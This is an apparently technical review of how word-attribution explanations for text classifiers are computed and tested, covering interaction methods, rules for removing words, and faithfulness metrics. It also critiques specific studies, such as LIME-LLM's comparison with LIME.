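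Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation but does not prove it, because the same words would also matter to a model that had misread the altered version.

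SPEX can fail when the coefficients are not sparse, which can happen when words are redundant. For "dull, boring, tedious", the empty group has a coefficient of 0.85 and each of the seven other groups has a coefficient of −0.05, so no small selection of groups stands out.

### Reducing the number of queries

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProxySPEX* that tens of thousands of queries per explanation are impractical for large models. Their method relies on a second regularity, that interactions tend to be hierarchical. If a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups made by leaving out one word usually have large coefficients too. In 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

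ProxySPEX queries the model on random kept sets and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before. ProxySPEX then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees without querying the model again. About 200 coefficients are enough to predict the target score as well as the full set does.

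Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one word at a time. For "not good", a tree can split first on "not", which has a large effect on average, and then on "good" within each branch. A tree would have more trouble with two words that mattered only as a pair, since neither would look useful for the first split.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on four datasets, with inputs of up to 512 words. It matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, and predicted the target score about 15% to 25% better than a linear model of single features. The linear model stopped improving as the number of queries grew, which is good evidence that it was limited by interactions and not just sampling error. But ProxySPEX still takes many queries. The smallest number they tried for a text of d words was 2d log<sub>2</sub> d, or about 4,900 for 300 words, close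 to LIME's default of 5,000.

### What the reader loses

A list of 200 coefficients is much harder to read than a text with each word shaded by its score. The coefficients are also unintuitive, because the one for "not" is positive although the word lowers the probability of "positive". Software can convert the coefficients into effects and show only the largest, but this brings back some of the original problem, because the omitted interactions may matter for a particular edit. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that examining interactions by hand can be slow and that each kind of input needs its own way of displaying them.

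Like a word's score, a pair's score can be an average over cases that differ. In the three-word review, the interaction between "dull" and "boring" is −0.4 if "tedious" is absent and 0 if it is present. The Fourier coefficient corresponds to the average, −0.2, which is not the interaction in either case. Reporting the three-word interaction as well would remove the ambiguity but make the explanation even longer.

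For a short phrase like "not good", the table of four probabilities is easier to understand than any set of scores. A table can also work for a longer text once a method such as SPEX has picked out a few words that seem to interact. A user can then delete each combination of those words, keep the rest of the text unchanged, and read the model's outputs. For the four words in the trolley example, this would take 16 queries.

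## What should replace a removed word

When we use any of these scores and tables, we take the model's output for an altered text as evidence about the missing words, but the output may also change because the altered text is strange. *LIME-LLM* gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad" when LIME deletes two words. If the probability of "negative" then changes, "The" and "was" may have mattered, or a classifier trained on whole sentences may be responding unpredictably to a fragment. "Movie bad" is an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike the texts in the model's training data.

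Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, measured how much such changes lower the accuracy of three classifiers built on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The table gives the loss in percentage points:

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Pairs of sentences | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced with BERT's suggestions | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
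| Many words deleted, as in LIME | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Occlusion by deletion therefore seems fairly safe, because a text missing one word is still close to normal. LIME deletes about half the words on average, and SHAP also uses texts with many words missing, so both depend much more on the removal rule. The accuracy figures overstate the problem, though, because removing half the words also removes information, and even an ideal classifier would then make more mistakes. A model can also behave differently on unnatural inputs than on real ones, so harmless-looking scores do not prove that the model is harmless.

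### Six ways to remove a word

One of the film reviews that Pham and colleagues used contains the words "it is a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". This is what a model receives when different rules remove "stepping":

| Removal rule | Input to the model |
|---|---|
| Deletion | it is a good stone for director Sprecher |
| Mask token (shown as ■) | it is a good ■ stone for director Sprecher |
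| Zero embedding | the original sentence, with zeros as the embedding of "stepping" |
| Attention mask | the original sentence, with "stepping" hidden from the model's other positions |
| Independent replacement | it is a good Tuesday stone for director Sprecher |
| Conditional replacement | it is a good rolling stone for director Sprecher |

The attention mask works on transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and most current language models. A transformer processes each token by combining information from other tokens, and the mask blocks information from the removed one. The attention mask and the zero embedding both require access to the model's internals. A customer with only black-box access can delete or replace words, and can use a mask token if the model accepts one.

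Independent replacement draws a word from other texts regardless of context, while conditional replacement draws one that is likely given the remaining words. Both methods usually average the model's output over many draws.

Whether a mask token is a neutral replacement depends on the model's training. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses mask tokens to explain large language models, for example replacing "green" in "He is a green hand", and claims that this removes the word's meaning without creating off-distribution effects. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this for most large language models. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to represent "no information at this position". Models trained only to predict the next token have no token that has learned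 this meaning, and zero embeddings and padding tokens are off-distribution for them. The second argument is more convincing, because a model does not learn to ignore a token just because it is called a mask.

The SHAP library's text tool lets users choose the mask token, so they can explain the same decision with several replacements and see which scores change.

### Likely replacements or independent ones

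Covert and colleagues favour conditional replacement. Let x<sub>S</sub> be the kept words and r one way of filling the gaps. The target score is then the average output over all the ways of filling them, weighted by their probability given the kept words:

u(S) = Σ<sub>r</sub> p(r | x<sub>S</sub>) × f(x<sub>S</sub>, r)

Covert and colleagues start from what a classifier's output means. If f estimates the probability of "positive" given the whole text, u(S) should be the probability of "positive" given only the kept words. Suppose the gap in "a ___ film" holds "good" three quarters of the time and "bad" otherwise, and the classifier returns 0.9 for "a good film" and 0.1 for "a bad film". By the laws of probability, the output for the text with the gap must be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. They prove that, for a given distribution of texts, conditional replacement is the only rule that always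 agrees with these laws. A fixed replacement agrees with them only for imaginary data in which every missing position holds that replacement.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, favour independent replacement, which uses p(r) in the formula instead of p(r | x<sub>S</sub>). They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, and ask what happens when someone sets some inputs to fixed values and leaves the rest alone. Typing "Kong" into one position does not change the word before it, even though reading "Kong" in a text tells us that the word before it is probably "Hong". The other inputs should therefore keep their usual distribution.

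They illustrate the difference with a model that has two inputs and ignores one of them. A version with words shows what is at stake. Suppose every text is either "Hong Kong" or "Las Vegas", each half the time. The model returns 1 if the first word is "Hong" and 0 otherwise, and ignores the second word. We want to explain its output of 1 for "Hong Kong":

| Kept set | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
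|---|---|---|
| (no words) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hong | 1 | 1 |
| Kong | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hong, Kong | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when "Kong" is kept and "Hong" is removed. Conditional replacement always puts "Hong" back, because no other word comes before "Kong". Independent replacement puts in "Hong" half the time and "Las" the other half.

With conditional replacement, restoring "Kong" first raises the target score by 0.5, and restoring it second doesn't change the score, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. "Hong" also gets 0.25. "Kong" therefore gets half the credit even though the model ignores it, just as measurements that the diabetes model ignored had non-zero scores. With independent replacement, "Hong" scores 0.5 and "Kong" scores 0.

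Conditional replacement causes a different problem for occlusion. When "Hong" is removed, the replacement is "Hong" again, so the model's output doesn't change and the only word the model uses scores 0. With independent replacement, the word scores 0.5.

However, independent replacement also gives the model texts that never occur, such as "Las Kong". Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland object to using it in risk management because it can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

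Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but their software for tabular data approximates it with independent replacement, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is correct and the definition is wrong, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately therefore make it worse.

They also tested both rules on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. They took the correct score to be a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, and independent replacement came closer to it. But on a linear model, independent replacement gives this score apart from sampling error, so the result is no separate reason to prefer it.

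*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that each rule is right for a different purpose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) disagrees, arguing that conditional replacement infers causation from correlation and should be avoided. Covert and colleagues accept that independent replacement may be better for users who want to know how the model calculates its prediction, but they recommend conditional replacement for finding hidden influences, such as bias related to a sensitive attribute.

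Suppose a hiring model ignores the word "she" but gives lower scores to applicants who mention a women's sports team. Conditional replacement can give "she" a negative score, because applications containing "she" are more likely to mention such a team. This is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether the model's decisions vary with gender, but it would mislead a developer looking for the word that lowered the score. Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about which words the model relied on.

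Their rule is hard to apply to text, though. In a table of patients, it can produce an unusual but possible combination of age and weight, but in text it can produce "a good Tuesday stone", which is as broken as a text with a word deleted. Researchers who wanted natural texts have therefore mostly used conditional replacement, in which a language model suggests the words.

### When the missing word is easy to guess

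Input marginalization is a form of occlusion that replaces the removed word with words that are likely given the rest of the text. BERT predicts these words, and the method averages the classifier's output over them, weighted by BERT's probabilities. Pham and colleagues used the ten most likely words.

For the gap left by "stepping", BERT gives "stepping" itself a probability of 0.9793, followed by "rolling" at 0.0050 and "casting" at 0.0021. The average is therefore almost entirely the classifier's output for the original sentence. If p is the probability of the original word and m is the average output for the other words, the score is

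f(x) − [p × f(x) + (1 − p) × m] = (1 − p) × (f(x) − m)

The difference f(x) − m cannot exceed 1, so the score of "stepping", measured in probability, is at most 0.0207, even if the classifier depends entirely on that word. This is the same problem as with "Hong", but in a real sentence. It is common because BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the dataset, and gave its correct guesses an average probability of more than 0.8.

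Pham and colleagues confirmed the problem by giving the classifier's last layer new random weights. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", the scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" were near zero before the change and stayed near zero with three different sets of random weights. Across the film reviews, the change reversed the sign of a word's score 62% of the time with BERT's replacements and 71% of the time with deletion. An explanation should change when the classifier does, so this is good evidence against input marginalization for single words. BERT often put the same word back, which may also explain why replacing a word lowered accuracy less than deleting it in the table above.

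The case for replacement is stronger when many words are missing at once. Pham and colleagues built a version of LIME that fills each gap with BERT's most likely word. It agreed slightly less well than ordinary LIME with the words that people had highlighted. But it did slightly but consistently better when they removed the top-scored words from every text and retrained the classifier, which tests more directly whether those words carry information about the label.

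### Scores that partly reflect the random seed

In the Hong Kong example, we chose what the model returns for "Las Kong". A real network trained only on "Hong Kong" and "Las Vegas" would also return an output for "Las Kong", but its training data would not determine which one. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) bases its objection to off-distribution inputs on this point.

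They first reject a more familiar objection, that a change in output could come from either the lost information or the strangeness of the text. They reply that, for one trained model, replacing certain words is unambiguously what changed the output. A model for which the altered text was normal would have had different training data, so it would be a different model.

In their own objection, they suggest that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned from data to use words as evidence. Suppose someone trains a BERT classifier on single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its decisions by replacing words with the mask token. Each text has only one word, so every explanation compares the classifier's output for that word with its output for a lone mask token. The mask token never appears in the dictionary, so the output for it depends largely on other things,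 such as the training settings and the random seed, which fixes the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

Suppose two classifiers both return 0.9 for "dull" and agree on every other word, but one returns 0.5 for the mask token and the other returns 0.8. "Dull" then scores 0.4 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second. Both scores correctly measure the effect of replacing the word with the mask. But they differ because of how the classifiers respond to the mask token, which the training data did not shape, and a reader would probably think the two classifiers had learned different things.

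To find out which removal rules produce the least foreign texts, Hase and colleagues trained classifiers based on BERT and its variant RoBERTa, with ten random seeds each. The datasets were SST-2, which contains film reviews, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens under every rule, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the rule.

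The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the next-best rule by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. For BERT on film reviews, the zero embedding was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on film reviews. Averaging over words from a generative model was often more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

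This last result is surprising because conditional replacement is the rule that agrees with the laws of probability. With an ideal classifier and an ideal generator, no other rule could guess better on average from the words that remain. The poor result is therefore evidence against the available approximations, not against the principle. When 80% of a review is missing, a generator can easily produce a fluent review with the opposite opinion. The classifier may then classify the new text correctly and still get the original label wrong.

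Hase and colleagues solve this by changing the training. They added a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This makes texts with missing words a normal input for the model. Accuracy on such texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal rules almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

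Covert and colleagues prove that if training with missing inputs succeeds perfectly, the model's output for a partial text equals the conditional average. This gives the same result as conditional replacement without a generator. Training with missing inputs also partly answers the complaint that words the model ignores receive credit. If a classifier were trained to label texts in which "Hong" was sometimes hidden, it would learn to use "Kong" in those cases. A score for "Kong" would then reflect the model's actual use of the word, although the model still wouldn't need it when "Hong" is visible.

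The experiment shows that the new training makes models more accurate on partial texts. It gives less direct evidence about the influence of the random seed, because accuracy does not measure how much a word's score varies between seeds. Hase and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their method removes this influence. The method also requires training the model, so a customer with only query access cannot use it, and a developer who retrains a model to explain it gets explanations of the new model, not the original.

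### What it means to lose to a random search

Hase and colleagues also compared LIME with methods that search directly for a good set of words. They measured sufficiency, the fall in the model's confidence in its original prediction when only the chosen words are kept (lower is better), and comprehensiveness, the fall when those words are removed (higher is better). Both measures also depend on the removal rule, and *ICE* (2026) found gaps of up to 44 percentage points between rules.

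Random search draws sets of words at random, runs the model on each set, and returns the one with the best result. Hase and colleagues allowed every method the same number of model runs, usually 1,000 per explanation, and used the attention mask to remove words for both LIME and the searches. They tested classifiers with ordinary training and with the new training on five datasets, and random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of the ten comparisons.

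The margin by which LIME lost to random search varied a lot. On SNLI with ordinary training, LIME's sufficiency was 20.0 points and random search's was −1.5. But in seven of the nine comparisons that LIME lost, the gap was less than 3 points, and in one it was 0.07. On comprehensiveness, LIME beat random search in seven of the ten comparisons. The only method that consistently beat random search was another search, which starts from ten random sets and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the result.

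The search is expected to do well on sufficiency because it optimises sufficiency directly, which LIME does not. If the search had enough queries to try every set of the permitted size, LIME could at best match its score. LIME could score higher only if the budget were too small for the search to find the best set, and that result would show that LIME's coefficients are an efficient guide to sets with high sufficiency.

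Someone who wants a short list of words that preserves the prediction should therefore search for that list directly, because LIME's highest-scoring words are often not the best choice. However, the words the search finds are not necessarily the ones the model relied on. In "dull, boring, tedious", a search for one word could return "boring", which preserves the prediction perfectly, without showing that "dull" or "tedious" would work just as well.

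A search can also find sets of words that score well only because the partial texts used to test them are unlike the classifier's training texts. On SNLI, the sufficiency of the sets found by random search was 16.9 points worse for classifiers trained on partial texts than for ordinary ones. The sets' comprehensiveness was worse on all five datasets, by up to 24.2 points. Hase and colleagues argue that off-distribution texts make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence close to 0 or 1. If they are right, part of the search's success with ordinary classifiers came from exploiting off-distribution texts, the problem that training on partial texts is meant to solve.

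### Replacements from a large language model

BERT fills a gap with a likely word, which is often the original one. Large language models can follow instructions about what to write, so a method can ask for a natural sentence that differs from the original in a specific way. *LIME-LLM*, from January 2026, uses this to build the altered texts for LIME:

1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace, with a different choice for each altered text. The choice favours replacing words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words.
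2. Ask a language model, in the main experiments Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill the gaps without changing the kept words. Half of the twenty altered texts should preserve the classifier's prediction, and the other half should push it towards a different label.
3. Run the classifier on the twenty texts and fit a linear model as LIME does, but judge how close each text is to the original by meaning as well as wording.

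The instructions forbid synonyms of important words in the texts that should change the prediction, since replacing "terrible" with "poor" would leave the sentiment the same. Keeping the other words fixed is an advantage over LLiMe, an earlier method that paraphrases the whole text. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, tone and grammar together, which makes it hard to tell which change affected the classifier.

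The test used 150 texts that a BERT classifier had labelled correctly, 50 from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains positive and negative film reviews. The test used only hateful and offensive posts from HateXplain, a social media dataset, and only unacceptable sentences from CoLA, a dataset about grammar.

The measure was agreement with words that human annotators had marked as important. ROC-AUC is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5 and perfect agreement gives 1:

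| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| *LIME-LLM* | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The new method has the highest figure on every dataset, even though integrated gradients use the classifier's weights. But its lead on SST-2 is only 0.016, measured on 50 texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote the replacements, the figure fell to 0.578, well below integrated gradients, while Gemini 3 Flash gave 0.682. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the words at the top of the ranking, integrated gradients (0.483) and SHAP (0.455) both did better on SST-2 than the new method (0.425).

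LIME's figure of 0.255 on CoLA means that unmarked words outranked marked ones about three quarters of the time, which is a strong signal in the wrong direction. *LIME-LLM* explains the result by saying that broken texts give no signal about grammar, but scores without any signal would give about 0.5.

A sign error would produce this pattern in all three of LIME's results. LIME explains one class at a time, and a word that counts towards "unacceptable" counts against "acceptable". Suppose the experiment always used LIME's scores for the same class, whatever the classifier had predicted. If that class was "acceptable", every CoLA explanation would have its signs reversed, because all the sentences were unacceptable. On HateXplain, using scores for the "normal" class would have a similar effect, because the test contained no normal posts. On SST-2, which had equal numbers of positive and negative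 reviews, about half the explanations would be reversed and the average would be near 0.5.

The mistake is easy to make, because the LIME software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and CoLA uses 1 for acceptable sentences. Ferret, a toolkit for explaining text models, avoids it by specifying which class LIME should explain each time. Only the code of the *LIME-LLM* experiment could confirm that the mistake occurred there. If it did, reversing the scores would raise LIME's figure on CoLA to 1 − 0.255 = 0.745, well above the new method's 0.598. On HateXplain, LIME's figure would be roughly 0.664, compared with 0.627 for the new method. Until someone checks the code, the reported improvements over LIME of 34% to 135% are not reliable.

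The comparison with integrated gradients does not depend on LIME's signs, but it measures only agreement with annotators. That agreement reflects plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people think should matter, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the classifier relied on. If a classifier relies on a director's name, a faithful explanation should give the name a high score, which would lower its agreement with annotators.

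*LIME-LLM* may be especially likely to favour plausible words, because the language model is given the target label and the method tends to replace words that look important. In a review that contains both "dull" and the director's name, it would probably replace "dull" often and the name rarely, which leaves little evidence about the name. Twenty samples are also too few to determine all 21 numbers in the linear model for a twenty-word sentence without a penalty on large coefficients.

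The human annotations may partly reflect a language model's output. The main text says that two people labelled the test texts independently, but according to the appendix, a Claude model first marked the important words in the SST-2 and CoLA texts and two people then verified a subset. If the appendix is right, the model that marked the words belongs to the same family as the one that wrote the replacements.

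## How to test whether an attribution is faithful

Most tests of faithfulness change the text further and measure how the model responds, because nobody can mark the words a neural network relied on. Annotators can mark only the words that ought to decide a text's label. With a small decision tree, one can read the rule and compare the explanation with it, but a network with millions of weights has no rule that a person can read, which is why it needs an explanation.

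*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness relative to a particular model, a set of interventions (such as replacing words with a mask token) and a permitted error. To be faithful, attribution scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within that error, and the model's training must have prepared it for texts altered in that way.

For "not good", occlusion scores meet the first condition if the interventions delete only one word at a time, but not if they also include deleting both words. Most classifiers fail the second condition because they were not trained on partial texts. Calling an explanation faithful therefore means little without specifying which changes to the text it predicts the effects of.

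### Tests that remove words

A test called infidelity measures how well the scores predict such changes. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, describe it as altering the text at random many times and averaging the squared difference between the predicted and the actual change. If S is a random kept set and φ<sub>i</sub> is the score of word i, infidelity is the average of

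[(u(D) − u(S)) − Σ<sub>i∉S</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>]²

and a perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0. For "dull, boring, tedious", each word scores 0 with occlusion, 0.10 with equally weighted LIME and 0.133 with SHAP. The squared error depends on how many words the test deletes:

| Words deleted | Occlusion | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| Two | 0 | 0.040 | 0.071 |
| Three | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0 |

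Occlusion does best when the test deletes one or two words, and SHAP does best when it deletes all three. Part of this result follows from how the methods are defined, because occlusion is always exact for single deletions and SHAP is always exact for deleting every word. Across all eight sets of kept words, occlusion and LIME tie at 0.020, and SHAP has 0.033.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the ranking of the words. Let T be the top-scored words, for example the top 20%, and let the target score be the probability of the class the model chose for the full text. Then

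sufficiency = u(D) − u(T)

comprehensiveness = u(D) − u(D without T)

A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Both scores depend on the size of T, so Hase and colleagues average each one over sets containing 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

A deletion curve avoids choosing a size. The tester removes the words one at a time, starting with the highest score, and plots the target score after each removal. A steep early fall is a good result. The usual summary is the average drop, called the area over the perturbation curve or AOPC:

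AOPC = (1/d) × Σ<sub>k=1</sub><sup>d</sup> [u(D) − u(D without the top k words)]

These numbers depend on the model as well as the explanation. Take the two small trees that have the same Shapley values for a text of "food", "about" and "everything", with "food" first. Tree A returns 1 for "food" alone or for the other two words together, and tree B returns 1 for "food" with at least one of the others:

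| Test | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of "food" (lower is better) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Comprehensiveness of "food" (higher is better) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Output after removing "food", then "about", then "everything" | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AOPC | 0.67 | 1 |

The explanation has perfect sufficiency and the worst possible comprehensiveness for tree A, and the reverse for tree B. Choosing a different single word would not improve the bad score for either tree. AOPC is between 0.33 and 0.67 for tree A and between 0.67 and 1 for tree B, whatever order the words are removed in, so the best possible ranking for tree A scores the same as the worst possible ranking for tree B.

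*Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses toy models to show that both limits of the AOPC score depend on a model's inner workings. It concludes that many influential studies reached doubtful findings by comparing AOPC across models. It proposes normalising the score by each model's limits, which makes such comparisons possible. Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because the words of a twenty-word text can be removed in more than 10<sup>18</sup> different orders.

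### When the method and the test both remove words

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP compute their scores by removing words, and these tests check the scores in the same way. A method has an advantage if it removes words in the same way as the test and removes about as many. Gradient methods do not remove words, so a low result for them could mean that they describe the model badly or only that they describe its response to a different kind of change.

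*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) searches directly for rankings with high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. It uses a beam search, which builds a ranking step by step and keeps only the most promising partial rankings. The search beat LIME, the best of the ordinary methods in the comparison, even when it kept only one partial ranking at a time. With that setting it was more than ten times faster than LIME, and with 100 partial rankings it was still faster.

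The paper argues that anyone who accepts sufficiency and comprehensiveness as the standard of quality has no reason not to use the search. The argument is sound, and it fits the good results that Hase and colleagues got from searching directly for sufficient sets. But someone who still prefers LIME's scores must want something the two measures leave out, such as an estimate of how much each word counts. For that person, a better result on either measure is only indirect evidence that a method is good.

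High raw scores can be misleading because removing almost any part of a text can damage the output. *ICE* reports 120 tests that removed whole sentences from step-by-step reasoning. In 49 of them, the raw score passed a fixed threshold for a good explanation, but the chosen sentences did not clearly beat random ones. In one case, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, yet the chosen sentences beat random ones only 20% of the time.

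### The same explanation under two removal rules

The main experiments in *ICE* (Intervention-Consistent Explanation) compare each explanation with random sets of words and run every test with two removal rules. Deletion removes every word outside the explanation. Infill replaces those words with words from other texts in the dataset, but never with words that clearly indicate a label.

The first step is to measure how much of the prediction the explanation retains:

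retention = (u(T) − u(∅)) / (u(D) − u(∅))

A value of 1 means the chosen words preserve the whole prediction, and 0 means they do no better than an empty text. The second step calculates the same quantity for 50 random sets of words of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats. *ICE* calls an explanation faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near-random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%.

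Its worked example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The model gives the full text a probability of 0.78 for "positive" and an empty text 0.50. The explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive":

| | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | gorgeous seductive | gorgeous a seductive an |
| Probability of "positive" | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11/0.28 = 0.39 |
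| Win rate | 92% (46 of 50) | 68% (34 of 50) |

*ICE* labels the deletion result faithful and the infill result only weakly faithful, though a win rate of 68% counts as faithful on the paper's own scale. The explanation is the same in both tests, but the evidence for it is much weaker with infill. A single text gives little evidence with either method. The p-value is (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51, which is 0.098 for deletion and 0.33 for infill. The experiments therefore average the win rate over 500 texts per dataset.

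The experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets: short film reviews, long film reviews, news articles to sort by topic, and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other. Each explanation consists of the 20% of tokens ranked highest by either gradients or attention weights (the numbers inside a transformer that control how much each token draws on the others). The main tests do not include LIME, SHAP or occlusion, so they provide evidence about how to test attributions but don't show which of those three methods is best.

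The removal rule had its largest effect for Llama 3.2 on the sentence pairs. The win rate of attention was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infill, so the same explanations went from clearly better than random to worse than random. The win rate of gradients barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention was therefore slightly ahead of gradients with deletion but far behind with infill.

Changing the rule moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 cases (seven models on four datasets). Most differences were much smaller than the largest, and in half of the cases the two win rates were less than three points apart. On long film reviews, infill gave attention a higher win rate than deletion did for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that resembles a text.

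With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. In several short reviews, the gradient method gave its highest score to "a" and ignored adjectives like "gorgeous". Nine of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50% and may be no worse than random, since the 95% confidence interval that *ICE* gives for a win rate of 34.2% extends 5.5 points either way.

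The result also depends on how the test removes words and how the instruction to the model is worded. On short film reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% when words were deleted but 12.9% when an "unknown word" token replaced them. With deletion in both cases, rewording the instruction to GPT-2 changed the win rate from 72.7% to 43.4%.

*ICE* also checked whether plausible explanations tend to be faithful. For three of the models, it measured the overlap between the top 20% of tokens and the words people had marked in the sentence pairs, then correlated this overlap with the win rate for each text. All the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, the test could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but a strong relationship is unlikely. Agreement with human annotators is therefore a poor substitute for a faithfulness test, at least on this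 task.

A supplementary test on BERT compares LIME with gradients, integrated gradients and attention on five datasets. LIME retained more of the prediction than the other methods on short film reviews (0.617) and sentence pairs (0.450). On long film reviews, it retained 0.182, compared with 0.519 for gradients, and it came last on two sets of reading questions.

### Planting the answer

Another way to replace the missing answer key is to train a model whose most important words the experimenter already knows. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) did this in four steps:

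1. Take texts from a real dataset, insert made-up tokens such as "#0" or "#1", and label each text according to these tokens, whatever the rest of it says.
2. Train a classifier on the original data plus the new texts, which make the dataset 20% larger.
3. Check that this classifier labels unseen texts of the new kind almost perfectly, and that a classifier trained only on the original data does no better than chance on them.
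4. Explain the first classifier's decisions and count how many of the top-ranked tokens are planted ones.

The classifiers passed the check. Those trained on the new texts were at least 99.7% accurate, and the others were 50% accurate. The planted rules were of three kinds. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, that token decides the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

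The experiments used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments that might be toxic. They tested BERT and an LSTM, which is a kind of recurrent network. The table shows the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked ones, as a range over the three datasets. The LIME results use 3,000 altered texts with an "unknown word" token in place of missing words:

| Model and method | One token | Token plus context | Ordered pair |
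|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, length of the gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

The length of the gradient found nearly every planted token in BERT, but only about half of those in the two-token rules for the LSTM. Gradient times input did poorly on BERT and much better on the LSTM. LIME almost always found the token in single-token rules and missed some tokens in the other rules. Its worst result was still better than the worst result of either gradient method, which is an advantage for someone who can't tell what kind of network is behind an interface.

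The removal rule also affected LIME here. For the context rule on short film reviews with BERT, LIME scored 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. The paper suggests that the unknown-word token did better than the mask token because only the former appeared in BERT's training data for the task. For the context rule on the toxic comments with the LSTM, LIME scored higher with deletion (0.96) than with the unknown-word token (0.85).

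This test is more convincing than a deletion curve because it compares the explanation with something the experimenter put into the model and doesn't reward a method for removing words. However, the results come from a single training run, and the experiments did not include SHAP or occlusion. Real classifiers also rarely depend on a single token that determines the output. And a method can pass the test without revealing the rule, since a reader who sees "#0" and "#1" highlighted cannot tell that their order matters.

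### Earlier comparisons, and why the methods disagree

Atanasova and colleagues compared LIME, occlusion and a sampling estimate of Shapley values with several gradient methods in 2020. To test faithfulness, they masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in each text in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and measured how quickly the classifier's performance fell. The gradient methods did best on this test. Of the other three methods, LIME ranked first, Shapley sampling second and occlusion last.

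That ranking comes from an average of five properties, one of which is agreement with human annotators, so it mixes faithfulness with plausibility. It also varied across the nine combinations of network and task. Among the three methods, LIME had the highest average in five combinations, Shapley sampling in three and occlusion in one.

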